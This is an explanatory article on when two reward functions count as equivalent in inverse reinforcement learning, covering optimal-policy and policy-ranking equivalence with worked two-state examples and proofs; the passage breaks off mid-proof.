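# When two reward functions count as the same in inverse reinforcement learning: shared optimal policies or a shared ordering of policies

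## Rewards, policies and the problem of inferring one from the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Someone must first write the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent can take. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of finding a reward function that accounts for behaviour that has already been recorded. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

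Economists have long studied nearly the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples from both fields. A labour economist observes workers choosing between job offers and wants to infer what they value in a job. A health researcher studies physicians' treatment decisions to learn how they weigh risk against benefit. An engineer records expert drivers and wants a reward that would make a machine drive as they do.

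In all these cases many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Several can fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Since we can't expect a method to recover the demonstrator's exact reward, we have to specify which respects matter and ask whether the learned reward agrees with the true one in those.

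### Acting in a Markov decision process

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the transition function $\tau$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. That probability depends only on $s$ and $a$, not on how the agent reached $s$, which is what "Markov" means. A starting distribution $\mu_0$ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it is delayed. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. The environment is everything in the MDP except $R$.

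A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Policies are stationary here (the probabilities do not change over time) and may be random; a policy that always takes the same action in a given state is deterministic. The expected return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from the starting distribution:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\bigr].$$

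$J$ scores whole policies. For single actions one uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the best return available after taking $a$ in $s$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Bigr).$$

In words, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward of the present step plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state onward. $Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, but exactly one function satisfies it because $\gamma$ is below 1. An action is optimal in $s$ if it maximises $Q^*(s,a)$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy optimal if, in every state, it gives positive probability only to optimal actions. This condition is slightly stronger than maximising $J$, as a small example will show.

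### An environment with two states

Suppose an environment has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two actions, stay and go. Staying always keeps the agent where it is, and going always moves it to the other state. The agent starts in $s_1$, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. Reward A gives 1 for staying in $s_2$ and 0 for everything else.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward A | $Q^*$ under reward A |
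|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | stay | $s_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $s_1$ | go | $s_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | stay | $s_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| $s_2$ | go | $s_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column is easiest to fill in starting from $s_2$, where the reward is. An agent that stays there forever receives a discounted total of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, which is the maximum because no step gives a reward above 1. Going from $s_1$ gives no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 2 one step later, so its value is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Staying in $s_1$ gives no reward and leaves the agent in a state worth 1, so its value is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Going from $s_2$ also has value 0.5, because it gives no reward and leads to $s_1$.

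The only optimal policy is therefore to go in $s_1$ and stay in $s_2$. Call it "go, then stay". It returns $0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$. There are three other deterministic policies and each returns 0: "go, then go" shuttles between the states without ever staying in $s_2$, and the two policies that stay in $s_1$ never reach $s_2$ at all. Random policies fill the space between. If $p$ is the probability of going in $s_1$ and $q$ the probability of staying in $s_2$, solving the two value equations gives

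$$J = \frac{2pq}{2 + p - q},$$

so an agent that flips a fair coin in both states gets 0.25.

The same environment shows why an optimal policy must do more than maximise $J$. Suppose the reward were instead 1 for staying in $s_1$. An agent that starts in $s_1$ and stays there gets the maximum return of 2 whatever its policy prescribes for $s_2$, because it never reaches $s_2$. But the better action in $s_2$ is to go back to $s_1$, so a policy that stays in both states maximises $J$ without being optimal in the stricter sense. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Skalse and Abate (2023), *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the looser definition, under which any policy that maximises $J$ is optimal. The stricter definition is more convenient here because it lets the set of optimal policies and the sets of optimal actions in each state determine each other.

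### What people want the reward for

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from an observed policy, typically in a known environment. People do this for two different reasons.

The engineer with the recordings of drivers wants a reward as a means to make the machine drive well by imitating them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this case, using driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. The paper treats the demonstrator's reward as a weighted sum of known features, $R = \theta \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ might record hard braking or time spent above the speed limit and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why imitation can then succeed without the right $\theta$. The expected return of any behaviour is the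 dot product of $\theta$ and its expected discounted feature totals. If the imitator's totals match the demonstrator's, their returns are equal for every $\theta$, including the true one, so the machine does exactly as well as the driver under the driver's own reward.

That argument applies to the environment in which the matching took place. A policy copied into an environment with different dynamics can fail. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give this as the reason for learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour directly (*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*). Even then, the reward matters to the imitator only because of the behaviour it produces.

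The other reason to infer a reward is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Ng and Russell already mention finding the reward that a natural system optimises, and researchers have since used IRL to study animal behaviour and human preferences. If a health researcher wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, a learned reward that misstates this is a failure even if it reproduces every treatment decision. The identity of the reward matters in itself only for this purpose, which is mainly the one Skalse and Abate have in mind.

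### Three models of the demonstrator

Both purposes require an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy follows from its reward. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under $R$, so that $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$ only if $a$ maximises $Q^*(s,a)$. Under reward A such a demonstrator always goes in $s_1$ and always stays in $s_2$. When two actions tie, any mixture of them is optimal, so the model does not determine a unique policy. Skalse and Abate therefore consider only which actions the demonstrator takes in each state, not how often it takes them. The model is hard to apply to people because a single mistake contradicts it.

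Boltzmann rationality makes room for slips. The demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions with more:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a')\right)}, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

When $\beta$ is near 0, the demonstrator is almost equally likely to choose either action, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches an optimal one. Under reward A and $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator goes from $s_1$ with probability 0.62 and stays in $s_2$ with probability 0.82. Mistakes are more likely in $s_1$ because they lower the return by only 0.5 there, against 1.5 in $s_2$. Conventions for $\beta$ differ. Lazzati and Metelli write $\exp(Q^*/\beta)$, so a larger $\beta$ means more noise.

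In the maximal causal entropy (MCE) model the randomness is part of what the demonstrator maximises:

$$J^{\mathrm{MCE}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right].$$

Here $H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha > 0$ is the weight of this bonus. The entropy is "causal" because each term depends only on information available when the agent acts, not on later states. Gleave and Toyer describe the bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which suits human demonstrators.

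Kang derives the resulting policy one state at a time, for $\alpha = 1$; the general case runs the same way. Let $x_a$ be the value of action $a$ in some state, and choose probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a x_a + \alpha H(q)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, makes $x_a - \alpha \log q_a$ the same for every action. Hence $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp(x_a/\alpha)$, and the maximum is $\alpha \log \sum_a \exp(x_a/\alpha)$, a smoothed version of the largest $x_a$. Put this smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one in the equation for $Q^*$ and the result is the soft Q-function:

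$$Q^S(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\bigl(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The MCE policy takes $a$ in $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha)$.

This is a different model from the Boltzmann one, although the formulas look similar. $Q^*$ is calculated as if the demonstrator acted optimally from the next step on, although a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator will keep making mistakes. $Q^S$ includes both the later randomness and the bonus for it. Under reward A with $\alpha = 1$, the MCE demonstrator goes from $s_1$ with probability 0.59 and stays in $s_2$ with probability 0.79, both a little lower than before. The bonus raises the value of $s_1$ more than that of $s_2$, and the gap between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.70, so there is less to gain by moving.

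The economists derive the MCE policy differently. In their model, the agent always picks the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. Kang shows that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for extreme values) with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities exactly match those of the MCE model with $\alpha = 1$, so an observer could not distinguish the two explanations from any record of states and actions.

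### Counting different rewards as the same

An equivalence relation is a rule for counting things as the same. It must satisfy three conditions: every reward is equivalent to itself; if $R_1$ is equivalent to $R_2$, then $R_2$ is equivalent to $R_1$; and if $R_1$ is equivalent to $R_2$ and $R_2$ to $R_3$, then $R_1$ is equivalent to $R_3$. The relation divides the set of all rewards into equivalence classes, which are non-overlapping groups whose members are all equivalent to one another.

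Each behavioural model defines a relation of this kind, in which two rewards are equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour. This grouping is the model's ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), which works with the MCE model, picks a representative from each class by setting the reward of an action to the logarithm of its probability, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. For the MCE demonstrator just described, that reward is $-0.88$ for staying and $-0.53$ for going in $s_1$, and $-0.23$ for staying and $-1.58$ for going in $s_2$. Reward A, with a 1 and three zeros, looks quite different but produces the same MCE policy. With the logarithmic reward, the smoothed maximum in each state is the logarithm of the summed probabilities, which is $\log 1 = 0$, so the soft Q-function is $\log \pi$ and the formula gives back $\pi$.

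One equivalence relation is finer than another, and the second is coarser, if any two rewards that are equivalent under the first are also equivalent under the second. Under the finest relation, only identical rewards are equivalent, and under the coarsest, all rewards are. Skalse and Abate use this comparison to decide when behaviour is informative enough for a given use. If the data separate rewards at least as finely as the use requires, the remaining ambiguity is harmless because any reward that fits the data will serve.

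We must still choose which rewards to treat as the same, and for a fixed environment there are two standard choices. Two rewards are OPT-equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies. They are ORD-equivalent if they rank every pair of policies the same way by expected return. ORD-equivalence is the finer relation, because rewards that give the same ranking also have the same optimal policies, but the converse fails. For example, a reward is OPT-equivalent to reward A exactly when going is the only optimal action in $s_1$ and staying is the only optimal action in $s_2$. To be ORD-equivalent to reward A, it must also tie "go, then go" with the two policies that never leave $s_1$, and rank all the random policies as reward A does.

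Skalse and Abate chose these two relations in their 2023 paper because they expected both to be informative in almost any context. They add that someone who already knows what the learned reward will be used to compute can instead decide which rewards count as the same based on that use.

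## Rewards with the same optimal policies

Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are OPT-equivalent when they have exactly the same optimal policies, but it is usually easier to compare actions. Let $O_1(s)$ and $O_2(s)$ be the sets of actions that are optimal in state $s$ under $R_1$ and $R_2$, respectively. These sets determine which policies are optimal, since a policy is optimal when it takes only actions from them. The optimal policies also determine the sets, because an action belongs to $O_1(s)$ exactly when some policy that is optimal under $R_1$ takes it in $s$ with positive probability, and likewise for $O_2(s)$. So $R_1$ and $R_2$ are OPT-equivalent exactly when $O_1(s) = O_2(s)$ in every state.

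Under reward A, going is the only optimal action in $s_1$ and staying is the only optimal action in $s_2$. Its negative, $-$A, gives the agent a reward of $-1$ for each step it stays in $s_2$. An agent that never stays there gets a total reward of 0, which is the maximum, so under $-$A both actions are optimal in $s_1$ and only going is optimal in $s_2$.

### Sharing one optimal policy

An observer who has seen a demonstrator follow a single policy might accept any reward under which that policy is optimal. This is a much weaker requirement than OPT-equivalence. Every policy returns 0 under the zero reward, so every policy is optimal, and the zero reward shares an optimal policy with every other reward, including A and $-$A. But A and $-$A share none with each other, because an optimal policy must always stay in $s_2$ under A and must never stay there under $-$A. Sharing an optimal policy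 is therefore not transitive, so it is not an equivalence relation. Skalse and colleagues remark that this makes the case difficult to analyse in their framework, which sorts rewards into classes.

One can still fix a policy $\pi$ and ask which rewards make it optimal. Ng and Russell answered this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for rewards $R(s)$ that depend only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, starts from the requirement that $\pi(s)$ maximise $R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a) V^\pi(s')$, where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ onward under $\pi$. Every action in $s$ earns the same $R(s)$, so that term drops out. What remains is

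$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

In words, the policy's own action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. To get a condition on $R$ alone, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$ and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that always takes $a$. Since $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, we have $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, and the condition becomes

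$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The rewards that satisfy these inequalities form the feasible set of $\pi$.

In the two-state environment, let the reward be $x$ in $s_1$ and $y$ in $s_2$, and let $\pi$ be the policy that goes from $s_1$ and stays in $s_2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value of $s_2$ under $\pi$ is $2y$ and the value of $s_1$ is $x + y$. In both states, the action $\pi$ takes leads to $s_2$ and the alternative leads to $s_1$, so $\pi$ is optimal exactly when $2y \ge x + y$. The feasible set is therefore the half-plane $y \ge x$.

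Its boundary, $y = x$, consists of the constant rewards, including the zero reward. These make every policy optimal, including "go, then stay". Ng and Russell pointed out that the zero reward fits any policy. Such degenerate solutions are harder to spot when the reward can depend on the action. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 for staying in $s_1$, 0 for going from it, 1 for staying in $s_2$ and 1.5 for going from it. Every policy then returns exactly 1, even though the rewards appear to favor some actions over others.

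To avoid such solutions, researchers add a secondary objective that selects one reward from the feasible set. *Lecture 23*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, gives maximum margin methods as one way to do this and lists Ng and Russell's paper among them. These methods look for the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between $-1$ and $1$, the result in the example is $x = -1$ and $y = 1$. This rules out constant rewards, but the choice within $y > x$ is a convention, because the demonstrator's policy fits $x = 0$ and $y = 0.01$ just as well.

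### Optimal in every state

The condition $O_1(s) = O_2(s)$ applies to all states, including those that an optimal policy never visits. If "optimal" meant only that a policy maximises $J$, those states would not affect the comparison.

For example, let C be the earlier reward of 1 for staying in $s_1$ and 0 for everything else, and let C′ give 1 for staying in either state. For an agent that starts in $s_1$, the same policies maximise $J$ under C and C′, namely all those that always stay in $s_1$. But in $s_2$, the best action under C is to go and the best action under C′ is to stay, so an agent that started there would need a different policy for each reward.

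Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable, but the difficulty remains because the policies in question never visit $s_2$, even though it is reachable here. Under the stricter definition, the difficulty disappears because $Q^*$ does not depend on the starting distribution. The sets of optimal actions therefore don't depend on it either, and two OPT-equivalent rewards remain OPT-equivalent wherever the agent starts. Skalse and Abate also assert this independence in their 2023 paper, but C and C′ are a counterexample under that paper's looser definition.

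Unvisited states also limit what an analyst can learn from recordings. A demonstrator who starts in $s_1$ and acts optimally under C never enters $s_2$, so no recording shows what it would do there. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states is almost unconstrained, except that the rewards for transitions leading to them may have to compensate for it. Suppose an analyst who has only seen the demonstrator stay in $s_1$ proposes a reward of 10 for each step of staying in $s_2$. An agent in $s_2$ could then collect a discounted total of 20, which is worth 10 one step earlier, while staying in $s_1$ is worth 2. The analyst must therefore give going from $s_1$ a reward below $-8$ to keep staying the only optimal action there.

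### Changing the reward without changing the optimal actions

Ng and Russell's inequalities start from a policy. To describe an OPT class we start from a reward $R_1$ and want every other reward with the same optimal actions. Skalse and colleagues define a family of changes for this purpose. They call $R_2$ an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\psi$, which assigns a number to each state, such that for all $s$ and $a$

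$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\bigr] \le \psi(s), \quad \text{with equality exactly when } a \in O_1(s).$$

The definition is easier to use as a recipe. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R_2(s,a,S')\bigr] = \psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[\psi(S')\bigr] - \delta(s,a),$$

where $\delta(s,a)$ is 0 for the actions in $O_1(s)$ and positive for all others. So one picks any $\psi$ at all, then picks a positive penalty $\delta$ for each suboptimal action, and reads off the expected rewards. $R_1$ enters only through its sets of optimal actions. When the next state is random, the recipe fixes only the average reward over next states and leaves the individual rewards free.

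Reward A itself has this form. Its $\psi$ is 1 in $s_1$ and 2 in $s_2$, the values of the two states under optimal behaviour, and its penalties are 0.5 for staying in $s_1$ and 1.5 for going from $s_2$. Going from $s_2$, for instance, gets $2 - 0.5 \times 1 - 1.5 = 0$, as it should. (If one keeps these penalties and changes only $\psi$, the expected rewards change just as they would under potential shaping, which belongs to the next section.)

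A different $\psi$ can make the reward look very different from A. Let $\psi$ be 0 in $s_1$ and 10 in $s_2$, and let the penalty for staying in $s_1$ be 0.1. The penalty for going from $s_1$ is now 5. Going is still the better action because it leads to a state worth 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 5, exactly cancelling the penalty.

### Why the recipe gives the whole class

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are OPT-equivalent if and only if one is an optimality-preserving transformation of the other. The proof uses the optimal value of a state, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. By the equation for $Q^*$, it satisfies

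$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^*(S')\bigr].$$

No other function satisfies this equation. If two functions satisfied it and their largest difference in any state were $D$, the right-hand sides would differ by at most $\gamma D$. Then $D \le \gamma D$, so $D = 0$ because $\gamma$ is below 1.

Suppose first that $R_2$ is an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$, with some function $\psi$. Every state has at least one optimal action under $R_1$, so in every state the inequality holds with equality for at least one action. Hence

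$$\psi(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\bigr].$$

This is the equation for the optimal values under $R_2$, and it has only one solution, so $\psi = V_2^*$. The expectation on the right is then $Q_2^*(s,a)$. An action is optimal under $R_2$ when $Q_2^*(s,a)$ equals $V_2^*(s)$, and by the definition of the transformation, the two are equal exactly for the actions in $O_1(s)$. So $O_2(s) = O_1(s)$ in every state, and the optimal policies are the same.

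For the other direction, suppose that $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies, and therefore the same sets of optimal actions. We need to find a $\psi$, and $V_2^*$ will do. By definition

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma V_2^*(S')\bigr] = Q_2^*(s,a) \le V_2^*(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_2$. Those are the actions in $O_1(s)$, so $R_2$ meets the definition. This completes the proof.

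The first half of the argument also shows that $\psi$, though chosen arbitrarily, is the optimal value function of the new reward. The penalty $\delta(s,a)$ equals $V_2^*(s) - Q_2^*(s,a)$, the return an agent loses by taking $a$ once in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The recipe therefore lets one set the values of states and the losses from single mistakes independently.

It also follows that the sum of two OPT-equivalent rewards is OPT-equivalent to both. Adding their two inequalities gives the inequality for the summed reward, with the sum of their value functions as $\psi$. As before, equality holds for exactly the optimal actions. The average of several learned rewards from the same class is therefore also in that class.

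### Two rewards that agree only on the best policy

The simplest choice is $\psi = 0$ in both states, which gives optimal actions a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward. For example, let reward B give $-5$ for staying in $s_1$ and $-1$ for going from $s_2$, and let reward B′ swap these two values. Both are optimality-preserving transformations of reward A, and all three rewards have the same single optimal policy, "go, then stay".

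The rewards give quite different returns for other policies. The table gives the returns from $s_1$, including those of an agent that flips a fair coin in each state.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Return under B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, then stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go | 0 | −0.67 | −3.33 |
| Always stay | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Coin flips | 0.25 | −4 | −2 |

An agent that always stays receives the $s_1$ penalty at every step. The discounted number of steps is 2, so its return is $-10$ under B and $-2$ under B′. An agent that always goes is in $s_2$ at every other step, starting with the second, and receives the other penalty there. The discounted number of those steps is $0.5 + 0.125 + \dots = 0.67$, so its return is $-0.67$ under B and $-3.33$ under B′.

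So always going is far better than always staying under B, clearly worse under B′, and just as good under A. The definition doesn't limit such disagreements, since a penalty can be any positive number. If B's penalty for staying in $s_1$ were 5 million instead of 5, B would still be in the same class.

### Counting the classes

An OPT class corresponds to a choice of optimal actions in each state. The set must be non-empty, which leaves $2^{|A|} - 1$ possibilities per state, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Every combination across states occurs. Given any choice of sets, take $\psi = 0$ and let the reward be 0 for the chosen actions and $-1$ for the rest. With $|S|$ states the number of classes is therefore

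$$\bigl(2^{|A|} - 1\bigr)^{|S|}.$$

The two-state environment has $3^2 = 9$ classes, each of which has a simple member.

| | Only staying optimal in $s_2$ | Only going optimal in $s_2$ | Both optimal in $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only staying optimal in $s_1$** | C′ | C | −1 for going from $s_1$ |
| **Only going optimal in $s_1$** | A, B, B′ | −C′ | −C |
| **Both optimal in $s_1$** | −1 for going from $s_2$ | −A | zero reward |

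Ng and Russell's feasible set is a union of such classes. A reward makes "go, then stay" optimal if going is among the optimal actions in $s_1$ and staying is among those in $s_2$. Four of the nine classes meet this condition: those of A, $-$C and the zero reward, and the one in the lower left corner. If the reward may depend only on the state, as Ng and Russell assumed, only three of the nine classes have members: the class of A (when $y > x$), the class of C (when $y < x$) and the class of the zero reward (when $y = x$). No state-only reward is OPT-equivalent to C′, because in this environment the agent can move to the same two destinations from both states, and the more valuable one is the better choice from either.

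Ten states with three actions each give $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, classes. Only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ of them have a single optimal action in every state, and the rest involve ties. An arbitrarily small change to the reward can break a tie, whereas a reward without ties stays in its class under any sufficiently small change. Drawing the expected rewards of all thirty state-action pairs independently from a continuous distribution gives a reward without ties with probability 1.

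## Rewards that rank all policies alike

Rewards A, B and B′ have the same single optimal policy but disagree about the policies below it. ORD-equivalence rules out such disagreements. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are ORD-equivalent in a given environment if, for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Ties have to match as well, because two policies tie when neither is better than the other. Always going and always staying both return 0 under A, but always going returns more under B, so A and B are not ORD-equivalent.

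Showing that two rewards are equivalent is harder, since there are infinitely many pairs of policies to compare. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that one can instead check the rewards alone. Two rewards are ORD-equivalent if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive linear scaling turns one into the other.

### Three changes that keep the ranking

Positive linear scaling multiplies the reward by a number $c > 0$. This multiplies every return by $c$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative $c$ would reverse the ranking, and $c = 0$ would make all policies tie.

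S′-redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each state and action:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_2(s,a,s') - R_1(s,a,s')\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

In the two-state environment every action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can only change the rewards of transitions that never happen, such as choosing to stay in $s_1$ but ending up in $s_2$. Suppose instead that going from $s_1$ succeeded with probability 0.75 and otherwise left the agent in $s_1$. A reward of 0 for both outcomes could then become 1 for success and $-3$ for failure, because the expected reward would still be $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. The agent can't control whether it succeeds, so no policy can collect the 1s while avoiding the $-3$s, and every policy's expected return stays the same.

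Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. It uses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, which assigns a number to each state:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In effect the agent pays $\Phi(s)$ when it leaves $s$ and receives $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ when it arrives in $s'$. One step later it pays $\Phi(s')$ to leave again, and discounting makes that payment worth $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$, exactly what it has just received. Over the first $n$ steps everything cancels except the two ends:

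$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. The term $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, so

$$J_2(\pi) = J_1(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The agent's policy has no influence on where it starts. All returns therefore shift by the same amount, and the ranking survives.

Here is reward A after shaping with a potential of 0 in $s_1$ and 2 in $s_2$.

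| State | Action | Reward A | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | stay | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | go | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | stay | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | go | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

Every policy has the same return from $s_1$ under the shaped reward as under reward A, because the potential of $s_1$ is 0. "Go, then stay" still earns 1, but now gets all of it on the first step. Always going earns $1 - 1 + 0.25 - 0.25 + \dots = 0$, and flipping a fair coin in both states still earns 0.25. Yet someone reading the shaped reward might think that the demonstrator likes arriving in $s_2$, hates leaving it and doesn't care about being there, although being there was all that counted under reward A.

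Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition function and starting distribution. The equation for $J_2$ shows that shaping also preserves the entire ranking of policies, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the constant potential $c/(\gamma - 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, adding 1 to every reward is shaping with a potential of $-2$ everywhere, and it raises every return by 2.

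One can apply the three changes in any order. Scaling a shaped reward by $c$, for example, gives the same result as scaling first and then shaping with $c\,\Phi$. But the changes interact when rewards may depend only on the state and the action, as in much of the earlier work on ambiguity. Redistribution alone cannot change such a reward, and shaping alone takes it out of the permitted form unless $\Phi$ is constant, because the term $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ depends on the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that the two together can still change the reward, since shaping with any potential and then averaging over next states adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each action.

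### Return as a linear function

To show that no other change keeps the ranking, it helps to separate what a policy does from what the reward pays for it. The occupancy measure of a policy records the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Write $\bar R(s,a)$ for the expected reward of taking $a$ in $s$. The return is then a weighted sum,

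$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a),$$

in which the weights depend only on the policy and the environment. These are the weights for four policies in the two-state environment.

| Policy | Stay in $s_1$ | Go from $s_1$ | Stay in $s_2$ | Go from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, then stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

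Each row adds up to 2, the discounted number of steps. Reward A is 1 for staying in $s_2$ and 0 otherwise, so each policy's return under A is its entry in that column. Reward B is $-5$ for staying in $s_1$ and $-1$ for going from $s_2$, so the coin-flip policy has return $-5 \times 0.75 - 0.25 = -4$.

Which sets of weights can a policy produce? They can't be negative, and the visits to each state have to add up. The agent is in $s$ either because it started there or because it has just arrived:

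$$\sum_a \eta(s,a) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \tau(s \mid s',a')\,\eta(s',a').$$

Any non-negative solution of these equations is also the occupancy measure of some policy, which takes $a$ in $s$ with probability $\eta(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\eta(s,a')$. In states the agent never visits, the policy can do anything. Any weighted average of two such solutions is also a non-negative solution, so the occupancy measures form a convex set.

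That policy may differ from the one that averages the action probabilities. For example, the even average of "go, then stay" and "always stay" has weights of 1 for staying in $s_1$, 0.5 for going from $s_1$ and 0.5 for staying in $s_2$, so its policy goes from $s_1$ with probability 1/3. Its return under A is 0.5, halfway between the two original policies' returns of 1 and 0. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that goes from $s_1$ with probability 1/2 and then stays in $s_2$. Its return is 0.67, because an agent that fails to leave $s_1$ gets another chance on the next step.

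### Why no other change keeps the ranking

Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ are ORD-equivalent. The proof first shows that $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ for some constants $a > 0$ and $b$. It then shows that $R_2$ and $aR_1$ can differ only by shaping and redistribution.

If all policies tie under $R_1$, they also tie under $R_2$, so $J_2$ and $J_1$ differ by a constant and $a = 1$ will do. Otherwise let $\pi^+$ be a policy with the highest return under $R_1$ and $\pi^-$ one with the lowest. They are also a best and a worst policy under $R_2$, since the rankings agree. The return of any other policy $\pi$ lies somewhere between theirs, so there is a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 with

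$$J_1(\pi) = \lambda J_1(\pi^+) + (1-\lambda) J_1(\pi^-).$$

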